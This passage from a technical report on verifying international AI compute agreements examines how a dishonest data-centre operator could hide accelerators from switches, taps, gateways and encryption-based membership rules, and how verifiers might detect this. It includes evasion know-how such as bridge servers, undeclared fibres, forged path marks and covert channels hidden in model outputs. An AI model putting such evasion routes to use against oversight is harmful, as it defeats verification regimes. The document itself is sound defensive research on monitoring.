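*SDNsec* (Sasaki, Pappas and colleagues, 2016) makes each switch leave evidence in the packets. The design allows for compromised switches and servers that work together, but it too depends on a trusted controller, which shares a different secret key with each switch.

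When a packet enters the network, the first switch adds a header that lists the port through which each later switch must send it. The controller has protected each entry with a message authentication code, computed with that switch's key. A switch that receives the packet checks its own entry and drops the packet if the check fails. An altered switch therefore can't simply invent a new route, because the next unaltered switch would drop the packet.

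It could still reuse valid instructions from another route, so each switch also updates a mark in the header:

mark₀ = MAC(K₀, C)

markᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, markᵢ₋₁ || C)

Here Kᵢ is the key of switch i, C contains the numbers of the traffic flow and of the packet, and || again joins numbers end to end. If a packet travels from leaf A through spine S to leaf B, it should arrive with the mark

MAC(K_B, MAC(K_S, MAC(K_A, C) || C) || C)

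The controller has all three keys and can compute the same value. If the packet bypassed S, the other switches couldn't produce the right mark without K_S. The packet number lets the controller notice when a switch reuses an old mark.

For this route, the header adds 38 bytes, which is 19% of a 200-byte packet and 4.5% of an 850-byte one. Training traffic can use packets of about 4,096 bytes, for which the overhead would be under 1%. Sasaki and colleagues tested a software version on an ordinary server. Switches in the middle of the network forwarded packets as fast as a standard software switch, but those at the entrance were slower because the longer packets filled their outgoing links.

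Checking the marks takes more work. Sasaki and colleagues estimated that checking every packet in a data centre with 80,000 servers, whose links were 1% full, would take 69 eight-core processors. An AI cluster is far busier. If each of the 24,576 declared accelerators in the example sent 200 gigabits a second in 4,096-byte packets, the controller would have to check 150 billion packets a second, which would take about 8,800 of those processors. Checking a random sample of one packet in a thousand would take nine.

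Sasaki and colleagues measured SDNsec's speed but not its detection rate. They argue from the cryptography that it detects misrouting, and they acknowledge gaps in that argument. If several neighbouring switches are malicious, one can send packets on a detour through the others and then return them to the intended route. The packets arrive with correct marks, so the controller can't detect the detour. A malicious switch at the exit can also send packets out of the wrong port undetected, because the servers give the controller no feedback. An altered spine switch with a hidden leaf switch beside it could use the detour to give the leaf a copy of any packet.

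The keys are a bigger problem if the operator is dishonest. A correct MAC shows only that somebody with the key computed it, and the controller has every key. An operator that runs the controller can therefore produce a valid mark for any route, including one that no packet took. To rely on the marks, the verifier would have to run the controller and put the keys in switches that the operator can't open, which brings back the problems of sealed hardware.

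Shaghaghi, Kaafar and colleagues reviewed the field in *Software-Defined Network (SDN) Data Plane Security* (2018), a year after WedgeTail. They divided the methods into cryptographic marks, traffic statistics, test packets and acknowledgements, and criticised several proposals for assuming that all or most switches are honest. They judged that only SPHINX and WedgeTail had practical implementations and realistic tests, and that only WedgeTail met all their requirements. This assessment is not neutral, because the lead authors had designed WedgeTail.

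Hardware was another obstacle to cryptographic marks. Wang, Mittal and Rexford (2021), in *Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings*, reported that fast programmable switches then offered no secure hash function, only CRC, a code for catching accidental errors. They also examined six security programs written for such switches and found ways to attack all of them. An ordinary computer can easily find an input that produces a given 32-bit CRC value, since this takes at most about 4.3 billion tries. If SDNsec's marks used CRC instead of a proper MAC, an altered switch could forge them.

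### Why the tests favour an honest operator

An honest operator can supply the secret keys, the trustworthy machines at both ends of each path, and the true list of intended routes that these methods need. If an intruder then drops or diverts packets, the operator can measure the effect. Copying packets is harder to detect if the copies leave through an unmonitored port.

The auditor loses all three if the operator is dishonest. Barak and colleagues assume that the receiver is honest, but here the operator owns both the sender and the receiver. The operator can also include the hidden servers in the rules, so that packets to them follow their expected paths, and give the auditor a copy without those entries.

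The dishonest operator also has no reason to disrupt traffic, because it wants the hidden accelerators' packets to arrive as much as any others. Perlman points out that a network may keep working despite faulty nodes without being able to identify them. One of her designs guarantees that two honest nodes can communicate if at least one path of honest nodes and working links connects them. Another, with less overhead, needs f + 1 separate paths to tolerate f failures. An operator could meet either guarantee with any number of undeclared machines attached.

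A verifier could put its own measuring equipment at a few endpoints to get some traffic counts that the operator didn't produce. But it could learn very little about the size of a training run even from accurate counts.

### Counting the members of a ring

Suppose the verifier trusts one declared accelerator and its network card completely, and wants to know how many other accelerators are in the same run. If they average their gradients with a ring all-reduce, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, as noted earlier. That formula follows from the steps of the procedure. Each of the N members starts with its own set of gradients, of size G, and divides it into N pieces. The procedure has two stages:

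1. At each step, every member sends one piece to the next member, which adds its own values to that piece. After N − 1 steps, each member has the complete sum for one piece.
2. The members pass the completed pieces around the ring for another N − 1 steps, until everyone has all of them. Each then divides the sums by N to get the average.

Every step involves sending one piece of size G/N, so each member sends

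2(N − 1) × G/N = 2G(1 − 1/N)

As N grows, this approaches 2G and almost stops changing.

| Members of the ring | Data each member sends, as a multiple of G |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0000 |
| 8 | 1.7500 |
| 768 | 1.9974 |
| 1,024 | 1.9980 |
| 24,576 | 1.99992 |
| 32,768 | 1.99994 |

In a single block, the hidden accelerators make only the 0.03% difference. If one ring spanned the whole cluster, the difference would be about 0.001%. To detect even the larger difference, the verifier would have to know G to within 0.03%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, overstating the size by 23 million parameters would account for all the extra traffic. Retransmitted packets and other traffic on the same card could also easily obscure it.

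The number of steps is more informative, since a ring of 768 takes 1,534 steps and a ring of 1,024 takes 2,046. But the network card detects only packets, and the software may divide the work among several rings. The software also requires N to run the procedure, so a verifier who could trust the software could read N directly from it.

Even knowing the true value of N might not help. The operator could put the 768 declared accelerators in one ring and the 256 hidden ones in another, and have a few machines combine the two results. This is the bridge that O'Gara and colleagues describe, inside a single block. An honest accelerator in the declared ring would correctly report 768 members and send exactly the expected amount of data. Only the machines forming the bridge would carry extra traffic, and the operator can choose them.

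Traffic tests can find packets that go missing or take the wrong route, but a verifier needs evidence of identity to find out which nodes belong to a training run. In Perlman's design, people maintain a list of the network's members and their public keys by hand, and designated "trusted nodes" broadcast it. She warns that one faulty trusted node could make many nonexistent members appear. In an audit, the danger is instead that real members will be missing, because the operator keeps the list and gains by leaving them off.

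## Network taps: observing the cables

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so a verifier can find out what passed between two machines without querying either of them. In a training cluster, gradients have to travel along some cable, whatever the switches report. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of taps to record and timestamp trading traffic, because traders sometimes try to hide what they did.

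### Splitting the light

Most of the longer cables in a data centre are optical fibres. A laser at one end sends pulses of infrared light to a receiver at the other. To tap a fibre passively, a technician splices in a splitter, which sends part of the light to the original receiver and the rest to the verifier's equipment. Splitters are often made by fusing two fibres and stretching them thin so that some light crosses from one to the other. Each direction of a link usually has its own fibre, so tapping both directions requires at least two splitters.

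A splitter is a piece of glass with no power supply, processor or software. Altered firmware on a spine switch still controls which pulses the switch sends, but it can't send one set to the neighbouring leaf switch and another to the tap, because both receive a share of the same light. If the verifier owns the splitter and the receiver and guards the fibre between them, the operator doesn't produce, carry or sign the reading.

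The amount of light the verifier can take is limited. Engineers express the loss in decibels (dB):

loss = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that arrives)

A splitter that leaves 90% of the light on its original path causes a loss of 0.46 dB in theory, and imperfections and splices can add another 0.3 dB. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), assumes a loss of 0.35 dB for each connector, and a link in NVIDIA's reference design has four. With 100 metres of fibre, the total is about 2.2 dB. One common type of 400-gigabit link may tolerate only 2.7 dB. A splitter that diverts 30% of the light would push the link over this limit, because the cable maker Siemon specifies a loss of up to 2.1 dB for the splitter alone, and the four connectors add 1.4 dB.

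The verifier's receiver then gets a tenth of the light. Cankaya estimates that this may be enough for a sensitive receiver on today's 400-gigabit links, but that links four times as fast will probably need an amplifier. Cankaya also infers from Meta's measurements of its own optical links that an extra half-decibel of loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet.

Some shorter links use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. Cankaya does not expect passive taps to be practical on these links, because they have little light to spare and no suitable amplifier exists. An operator could use single-mode optical modules and fibre instead. Cankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1% to the site's total cost if the operator orders them from the start, and about 1% if it replaces the multimode parts later.

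Copper cables, which connect accelerators within a rack, are harder to tap. Diverting part of the electrical signal at these speeds would leave the rest unreadable, so copper needs an active tap, which receives the whole signal, converts it to digital data and sends a new copy onward. Niagara Networks, which makes taps, notes that copper taps always need power. Its own have a fail-safe circuit that keeps traffic flowing if the power fails.

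Cankaya considers two ways of tapping the fast copper links between accelerators. The maker of a retimer, a chip that cleans up a weakened signal and re-sends it, could add an output for a copy of the data. This would delay traffic by at least about 60 nanoseconds at each retimer. The switch maker could instead add a monitoring output to the switch chip. This would cause no delay, but the verifier would have to rely on a chip inside the device under audit. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

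### Where to put the taps

The cost and value of a tap depend on which network it monitors. The figures below are Cankaya's own estimates, based largely on component prices. They exclude the cost of the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop an operator from routing cables around the taps.

| Placement | Traffic it carries | What the verifier records | Estimated share of site cost |
|---|---|---|---|
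| Site boundary | Users' requests and answers, administration | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, model weights, saved copies of a run | Hashes of everything | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links within racks | Fast exchanges between nearby accelerators | Nothing, for now | No estimate |

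Tapping the boundary is cheap because relatively little data crosses it. Cankaya calculates that 256 accelerators answering queries at full capacity send less than one gigabit a second to the outside world, and that a site with 200,000 accelerators sends about 600 gigabits a second. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts would cost $885,000 at a site worth about $9.3 billion.

The storage estimate is less certain than the table suggests. Cankaya's summary gives 0.3–0.5%, but the appendix gives 0.6–0.75%. The listed parts cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a group of 256 accelerators worth $12 million, which supports the lower range. Adding $40,000 to replace unsuitable optical modules would bring the total roughly to the higher range.

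Links between accelerators carry far too much data to store. A group of 256 accelerators might exchange up to 205 terabits a second with other groups. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time to the recording equipment. The link would be chosen at random, so the operator couldn't predict which one the verifier would record next. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would still produce about 20 gigabits a second.

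Supply could limit this plan more than price. The plan needs one optical switch for every 256 accelerators, or about 390,000 for the 100 million H100 equivalents that Cankaya uses as a projection for 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023. Cankaya therefore recommends starting at the site boundary, then adding storage taps, and extending to the links between accelerators over several years.

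This order puts the most useful evidence for checking a configuration last. Boundary taps can't record gradients that never leave the building, and storage taps mainly show which data and models the machines loaded. Only taps on the links between accelerators directly show which of them trained together.

### Tapping the example cluster

Suppose the verifier taps all 768 links between the declared leaf switches and the spines in each block of the example. The 256 cables from the spines to the hidden leaves are untapped, but any gradients that the hidden servers exchange with the declared servers through the spines must still pass a tap, because the declared leaves reach the spines only through tapped links.

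A packet from a hidden server would normally carry that server's address. Since the address is missing from the declared list, a single recorded packet could reveal the server. The altered spines could prevent this by replacing the address with a declared server's address.

To detect rewritten addresses, the verifier could compare the contents of packets entering and leaving each spine. A packet from a declared leaf should come out on another tapped link. Packets bound for the hidden leaves would enter the spine through a tap and never reappear, while packets coming back would leave it without having entered through a tap. The contents would therefore not match even if the traffic totals balanced, as they did in the counters discussed earlier.

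This comparison also requires taps on the links from the spines to the next tier of switches, and the verifier has to record the same packet in two places. An optical switch that samples one link at a time would almost never capture the same packet twice. Taps could instead select packets with a keyed hash of their contents, much as Barak and colleagues choose their test packets, so that every tap selects the same ones. Every link would then need its own processor, which would cost more than Cankaya's sampling plan.

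### Rerunning a training step

The verifier can also check whether the declared machines could have produced the recorded gradients. Suppose the 768 declared accelerators in a block produce gradients that add up to S in one training step, and the 256 hidden ones produce gradients that add up to h. For a run within a single block, the two possible averages are:

average without the hidden accelerators = S ÷ 768

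average with the hidden accelerators = (S + h) ÷ 1,024

Rerunning the step with the declared training data gives the first value, but the tap recorded the second. The two would match only if the average gradient from the hidden accelerators happened to equal the average from the declared ones, which is extremely unlikely because the two groups processed different data.

The operator could make the rerun match by attributing the hidden accelerators' training data to the declared machines, but the declaration would then include a third more data. If the operator did this across all 32 blocks, an estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens would give the true total, above 10²⁶ operations. The accelerators might stay hidden, but the count that the law uses would include their computation.

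*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a detailed version of this check. The developer first commits to its data, starting weights and model design by publishing hashes of them. During training, the auditor's taps hash the messages between servers. The auditor later picks a training step, and the developer reruns it and proves cryptographically, without revealing the model, that the result matches the recorded hashes.

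The rerun has to reproduce every bit for the hashes to match. GPUs don't normally guarantee this, because they may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. The central open engineering problem, they say, is reliably working out which packets carry which parts of a calculation. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

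Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version of their design in which an attested network card does the hashing instead of the auditor's tap. An operator could introduce this version sooner on existing equipment, but they consider it weaker against altered firmware and compromised suppliers. Neither version covers the links inside a server.

### Fibres that nobody declared

A tap provides no evidence about a cable it isn't attached to. In the example, undeclared fibres could connect a few declared servers directly to the hidden machines, and those servers could act as the bridge described earlier. Every packet on a tapped link would then have a declared address and follow an expected route, so only a rerun could reveal that the gradients didn't match the declared data.

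If the hidden accelerators trained a separate model among themselves, even rerunning the declared work would reveal no discrepancy. The verifier would have to search the building for undeclared cables and racks.

The same limit applies to whole buildings. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Cankaya's working paper, a commenter objects that a government and its companies could build data centres without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agrees, but treats the problem as outside the proposal's scope and as needing political more than technical solutions.

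### The Secure Gateway Device

The operator fears that a tap at the site boundary will leak secrets, and the verifier fears that the operator will tamper with it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) introduced "digital perimeters", which commit to a cluster's traffic with cryptographic records. It also concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions.

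Cankaya and colleagues build on this idea in their design for a Secure Gateway Device. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through one or more of these devices, which give the verifier hashes of the traffic but not its contents. For outgoing traffic, the device works as follows:

1. The prover and the verifier produce random numbers together in advance. Each side's device chooses a number and commits to it, for example by publishing a hash, before either reveals its choice. Combining the two bit by bit gives the shared number. If the prover chooses 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can control the result if the other chose at random.
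2. A component called an active warden overwrites header fields that the sender could otherwise choose freely. It fills some with the shared random numbers, including port numbers and the starting numbers for sequences of packets, and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the sender can't encode a message in the gaps between them.
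4. A hash processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends it to the verifier along a dedicated fibre.
5. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of every bit the verifier receives. The prover can recompute the hashes from its own records and confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. A component that the prover controls also evens out the timing of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this component hasn't changed them.

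In this arrangement, the two sides don't have to trust any of the same chips. The verifier relies on the hash processor, and the prover can check everything it sends. Both sides can compare the warden's output with the agreed random numbers. But both must trust the splitters and the optical isolators, which let light pass in only one direction. These parts have no circuits that could hide a malicious function, so they are much easier to inspect than a chip.

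The verifier picks some of the stored hashes to check. The prover sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which reruns the work and recomputes the hashes. After enough successful checks, the verifier gains confidence that the declared work left too little computing time for substantial secret work.

The design assumes that physical monitoring prevents data from leaving the building by any other route, and that the prover keeps all the data that was hashed. For 100,000 accelerators using a very wasteful message format, that data could amount to 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

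The Secure Gateway Device is still a specification, and nobody has yet tested a complete device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They note that other researchers have built wardens for links of that speed, and they expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

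The device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. In the example, however, the hidden accelerators contribute to a declared model, so their results can leave openly as part of it. The boundary record would help in that case only if the verifier also reran parts of the training.

### What engineers have measured

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of the part of a tap that hashes traffic after a splitter copies it. The engineers sent artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with a 32-core processor, and measured how much of it several hash functions could process.

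| Packet size | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | No function kept up, although the traffic generator could not fill the link either |
| 512 bytes | No function kept up |
| 1,500 bytes | All except BLAKE3 kept up, using 48 to 63 processor threads |
| 4,096 bytes | The fastest, AES-GMAC, needed only 16 threads |
| 9,000 bytes | All kept up |

Training traffic often uses large packets, so these results are encouraging for a single link. But the example cluster has 24,576 declared leaf-spine links and 3,072 declared servers, so putting one hashing server on each link would require eight hashing servers for every training server. Amodo Design also tried an NVIDIA network card with a built-in encryption engine. Its throughput peaked at about 162 gigabits a second because the data had to cross the card's memory twice. The engineers conclude that some verification plans will probably need custom hardware.

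The fastest functions in these tests, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key. Amodo Design sees this as an advantage, since a prover without the key can't forge the record. But such a prover also can't recompute the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Giving the prover the key would let it construct different data with the same AES-GMAC hash. BLAKE3, which Amodo Design tested without a key, avoids this conflict but kept up with the traffic only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest SHA-3, which also needs no key, and calculate that it could process about 410 gigabits a second on a reprogrammable chip costing around $4,000.

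Published measurements of a complete tap on a working AI cluster would be more informative. Ulyssean, founded in 2025, also builds hardware for AI data centres, but the profile by its investor, Entrepreneur First, contains no measurements.

Baker and colleagues make network taps one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, analog sensors and three methods that rely on people. They think any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. Operators could add some versions of taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around such devices until research progresses substantially. One open problem they list is how to show, from the data exchanged between accelerators, that a cluster ran only the declared work.

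### Larger copper racks

As manufacturers connect more accelerators with copper, less traffic crosses the optical links that a verifier can tap. NVIDIA plans to follow its NVL72 racks with NVL576, and Cankaya suggests that a single NVL576 rack could train what now counts as a frontier model.

A training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably have to send gradients between racks. A single rack with 576 accelerators could finish it in ninety days only if each did about 56 times the useful work of an accelerator in the example. Smaller secret runs, or secret use of a finished model, could fit inside one rack.

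Taps on the links between groups of Google's TPU accelerators, called pods, could also miss a frontier training run. A single pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so the run might never cross those links. Inside the pod, Google sends light in both directions along the same fibre and through optical switches, which leaves little light for a splitter.

Cankaya replies that a secret workload still needs instructions, and its results still have to leave the building. Taps at the boundary and on the storage network would therefore keep much of their value. This argument works better for detecting undeclared models than for counting the accelerators behind a declared one.

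### Encrypted links

A splitter can copy encrypted traffic, but without the keys the verifier can't compare the gradients inside with those from a rerun. The packets' addresses may remain readable, depending on how the encryption works. In many systems the server's operator has the keys and could store them for a later check. But if the prover can choose the keys freely, it could use that choice to send hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly, as with the random numbers for packet headers.

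Trusted execution environments are harder to accommodate because they hide the encryption keys even from the operator. According to Cankaya, most leading AI hardware still has unencrypted internal links, but NVIDIA is moving towards protecting its processors, accelerators and the connections between them. The parties could agree to turn encryption off on the tapped links. This would remove a defence against a malicious operator, although the boundary taps might help detect an operator that tried to export its customers' data.

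### Hidden signals

An operator might hide information in legitimate-looking traffic wherever the verifier can't predict every detail. The Secure Gateway Device removes many opportunities to do this in packet headers and timing, but a model's answers are harder to control. Even when the operator is honest, a rerun may give slightly different answers, so the verifier has to tolerate some variation, and a dishonest operator could use that variation to hide information.

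Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token. In the worst case, with 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in less than three days, assuming the whole cluster is answering queries at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers. Making the answers exactly reproducible would remove most of the capacity to send data out this way. Several developers have shown that exact reproducibility is possible under fixed conditions.

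Cankaya roughly estimates that hidden channels could carry about 100 bits a second across a boundary with strict controls. This is a guess made without data on what real AI data centres send across their boundaries, and Cankaya calls the capacity of these channels the most important unknown in deciding whether boundary taps are enough on their own. Secretly exporting 0.1% of the answers from a 100,000-accelerator cluster would take roughly 1.6 to 3.2 million bits a second, which is far above the guess for strict controls but well below the worst case for model outputs.

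Information could also escape without using the cables. Researchers have sent about 1,000 bits a second over three metres using unintended radio emissions from a computer's memory. Cankaya considers these channels a small risk if the site has basic shielding measures such as radio jamming. None of the estimates puts an upper limit on hidden messages sent into the data centre, since users can send a model almost any text.

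### Spying by the verifier

A tap on a cluster's internal links could copy model weights, gradients and customers' data, so the prover has good reason to fear a malicious verifier. Cankaya's working paper on low-trust verification argues that a compromised tap would still need a way to send out what it collected. If its only output is a fibre that the prover also monitors, the prover can recompute the expected hashes and detect any extra data. A malicious verifier might then try to use the inspectors and guards instead, so the paper suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

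Hashes can reveal short messages. If each hash covered a single token and nothing unpredictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up which one produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover sequences of up to about seven plausible tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would make such guessing impractical.

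Active taps carry the additional risk that the verifier could change traffic and corrupt a training run. To detect this, the prover can put its own splitters on both sides of an active tap and compare what goes in with what comes out. Passive taps on the links between accelerators avoid most of this risk because they don't re-send the traffic.

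## Keys and bandwidth limits that do not rely on the switch's word

If the declared accelerators encrypt everything they send and give the keys only to approved partners, an altered spine switch can still forward packets to an unlisted machine, but that machine can't read them. A verifier can also cap the bandwidth between groups of accelerators so that the groups can't exchange enough data to train together. Both methods work regardless of what the switches report, but they depend on who controls the keys and the caps.

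The encryption has to run end to end, between two accelerators or their network cards. Many networks instead encrypt the traffic on each cable separately. Each switch then decrypts every packet it receives and encrypts it again before sending it on, so altered firmware could still read and copy the data.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne's design with a small guarantee processor beside each accelerator, includes a procedure for handing out keys. It combines two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange short "session keys". They encrypt the training data with AES-GCM, a fast method in which sender and receiver share one key. AES-GCM also lets the receiver detect forged or altered messages. The procedure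 has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, with a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys. It either asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with an approval certificate, or looks them up in a local table, which the accelerator's manufacturer would typically supply.
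4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each partner's public key and sends it to that partner.
6. Each partner decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that the senders also have approval.
7. Each partner loads the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

Suppose the 768 declared accelerators in one block of the example encrypt and authenticate their traffic with session keys. The altered spines can still copy packets to the hidden leaf switches, but the servers behind those leaves don't have the keys and can't read the gradients. If the hidden servers send gradients of their own, the declared accelerators reject them as forgeries. The altered spines could still drop or count packets.

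The choice in step 3 matters most against a dishonest operator. If an outside authority issues the keys, the operator must report every cluster before it starts work, and the authority can attach limits on time or bandwidth. Under these approvals, at most 24,576 accelerators can exchange readable data. With a local table, any genuine FlexHEG device can join any other, so the operator could declare all 32,768 accelerators in step 1 without anyone outside the company learning of it.

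Each device uses a single session key for everything it sends, because training often involves sending the same data to many partners. If every accelerator in a block exchanged data directly with every other, the block would need 768 keys, compared with 294,528 if each pair had its own. Distributing the 768 keys would still take 589,056 public-key encryptions, or about 604 million if the whole cluster were connected this way. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central approval service could reduce this work.

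Sharing one key among many receivers weakens security. AES-GCM uses the same key to read and authenticate messages, so anyone who can read a message can also forge one. In a fully connected block, one compromised accelerator would hold the session keys of 767 others, about 25 kilobytes of data. It could pass these keys to the hidden servers, and the altered spines could then send those servers copies of every accelerator's traffic. The compromised accelerator would not have to carry any gradients itself. Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent. This would expose forgeries but would not stop the hidden servers from reading the traffic.

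Some switches add up gradients in transit, which reduces traffic. They can't add encrypted gradients, so Petrie and Aarne would make those switches FlexHEG nodes with their own keys. If an operator wants this feature, the verifier therefore has to trust the switches again.

Encryption also takes computing power, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting the traffic on PCIe, the connection to the server's main processor, about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits would avoid most of this overhead. Devices without them could authenticate a random sample of the traffic, which takes less computation but doesn't keep the data secret.

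### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues compare two rules for deciding which accelerators may communicate. Under the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues introduced in 2024, each chip can exchange data quickly with the other chips in its pod, a group chosen in advance, but only very slowly with anything outside it. The chips test for altered firmware or added devices and stop working if they find any.

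An adjustable cap limits how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip has a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator or other trusted body can change the cap. The chips periodically look up its current value and cut off communication if it has fallen.

The cap makes repairs easier than fixed sets do. Accelerators fail often in large clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace a broken chip in a fixed set as an open question. But an operator that forged the regulator's instructions could raise the cap on every chip at once. With fixed sets, it would have to compromise the root of trust of each pod it wanted to enlarge.

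A cap of two partners per chip would still permit a ring of any size, because each accelerator in a ring all-reduce has only two neighbours. The rule therefore has to limit the size of the whole connected group. Even then, it doesn't limit the total number of operations the group performs. At the speed assumed in the example, 24,576 accelerators stay below 10²⁶ operations for 90 days but pass that threshold after about 118 days.

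### What current hardware encrypts

The H100 has AES-GCM circuits for its PCIe traffic, which NVIDIA added so that customers could run confidential work on a single accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues judged that protecting work spread over several accelerators would probably require similar circuits for NVLink. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA had suggested its Blackwell chips might encrypt NVLink but had published no details. A year later, Cankaya still described the internal links of most leading AI hardware as unencrypted. By contrast, some network cards can already encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second as the data passes through.

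Manufacturers have a commercial reason to close the gap, because encrypted links also protect a customer's model from theft. Giving an outside party control of the keys is harder. A membership rule binds a dishonest operator only if the hardware blocks communication without an approved key and the operator cannot turn this off or extract the keys by opening the device.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place to add such control to existing machines. Traffic to the wider cluster already passes through it, and a third party might be able to replace it without help from the accelerator's manufacturer. Amazon's Nitro system already uses the network card as a security boundary between customers. However, large cloud companies have their own network management and encryption, which would be expensive to replace. Accelerators in the same rack that communicate over NVLink also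 bypass the card, so the card can control which racks exchange data but not which accelerators within a rack do.

### An approved machine as a bridge

An approved accelerator must decrypt gradients to use them, and it could then pass them to unlisted machines. O'Gara and colleagues describe one route, in which the accelerator sends data over PCIe to the server's main processor, which forwards it to other accelerators. This route is slower than a direct connection, and designers could slow it further by adding delay to PCIe.

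Storage is another route to the hidden machines, because an approved accelerator could save its results to a disk they can read. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the design, lists one possible remedy, which is to encrypt a model's weights so that only specified FlexHEG devices can use them. Keeping both routes closed requires the guarantee processor to control everything that leaves the accelerator.

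The number of approved machines an operator would have to compromise depends on how much traffic a large training run generates. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this traffic using DeepSeek-R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of gradients, at two bytes each, comes to 1.342 terabytes. The paper treats ten seconds as a reasonable time for one training step.

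The hidden accelerators can average their own gradients first, so the bridge has to carry only one set in each direction, however many machines are on either side. If the two groups exchange gradients at every step, the bridge needs

1.342 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 1.07 terabits a second each way

Three 400-gigabit ports can carry that. A training server often has eight such ports, so one compromised server out of the 3,072 declared in the example would be enough if the transfer can use the whole ten seconds. If the transfer had to finish in one second while the accelerators waited, the bridge would need 27 ports, or four servers. The keys make the operator's task harder because altering the spines is no longer enough, but the operator may still have to defeat the protection on only a few machines.

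With an exchange every 500 steps, the bridge needs 2.1 gigabits per second in each direction, about half a percent of one port's capacity. At one megabyte per second, each exchange would take 15.5 days, so five would fit in a ninety-day run.

### Limits between small groups

An interconnect limit applies such a cap around every small pod of accelerators while leaving connections inside it at full speed. To train one model together, pods must exchange gradients or other large intermediate results. They can answer queries separately, and the text of queries and answers takes up very little space.

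Scher and Thiergart calculated the bandwidth needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B, using pods of 128 accelerators. Training required about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, while incoming text for inference needed at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less. They then assumed that an operator could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, reducing the training requirement to 13.1 megabytes a second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would still slow that training by a factor of about 100.

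The bandwidth limit can't go between the declared blocks in the example, because those blocks are openly training together. It is useful if the operator declares its other 8,192 accelerators as servers for users, a claim that the electricity meters couldn't test. A working limiter around each group of 128 would keep those accelerators from contributing much to the declared run by exchanging gradients. One group alone would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in ninety days, 1/250 of the American threshold.

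Small pods also make a bridge harder to build. The operator would have to defeat 64 limiters to connect all 8,192 accelerators to the run at high speed, whereas one compromised server might be enough to join two large clusters. But accelerators that the operator never declared have no limiter.

Scher and Thiergart's version would use special network equipment with a physical switch that limits bandwidth to either about 1 megabit a second or 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors could check the switch's position, in person or by camera, without access to the operator's code, data or model. They would also have to look for other ways data could leave the pod. A concealed radio running at 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, might carry enough data for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest surrounding each pod with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio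 signals.

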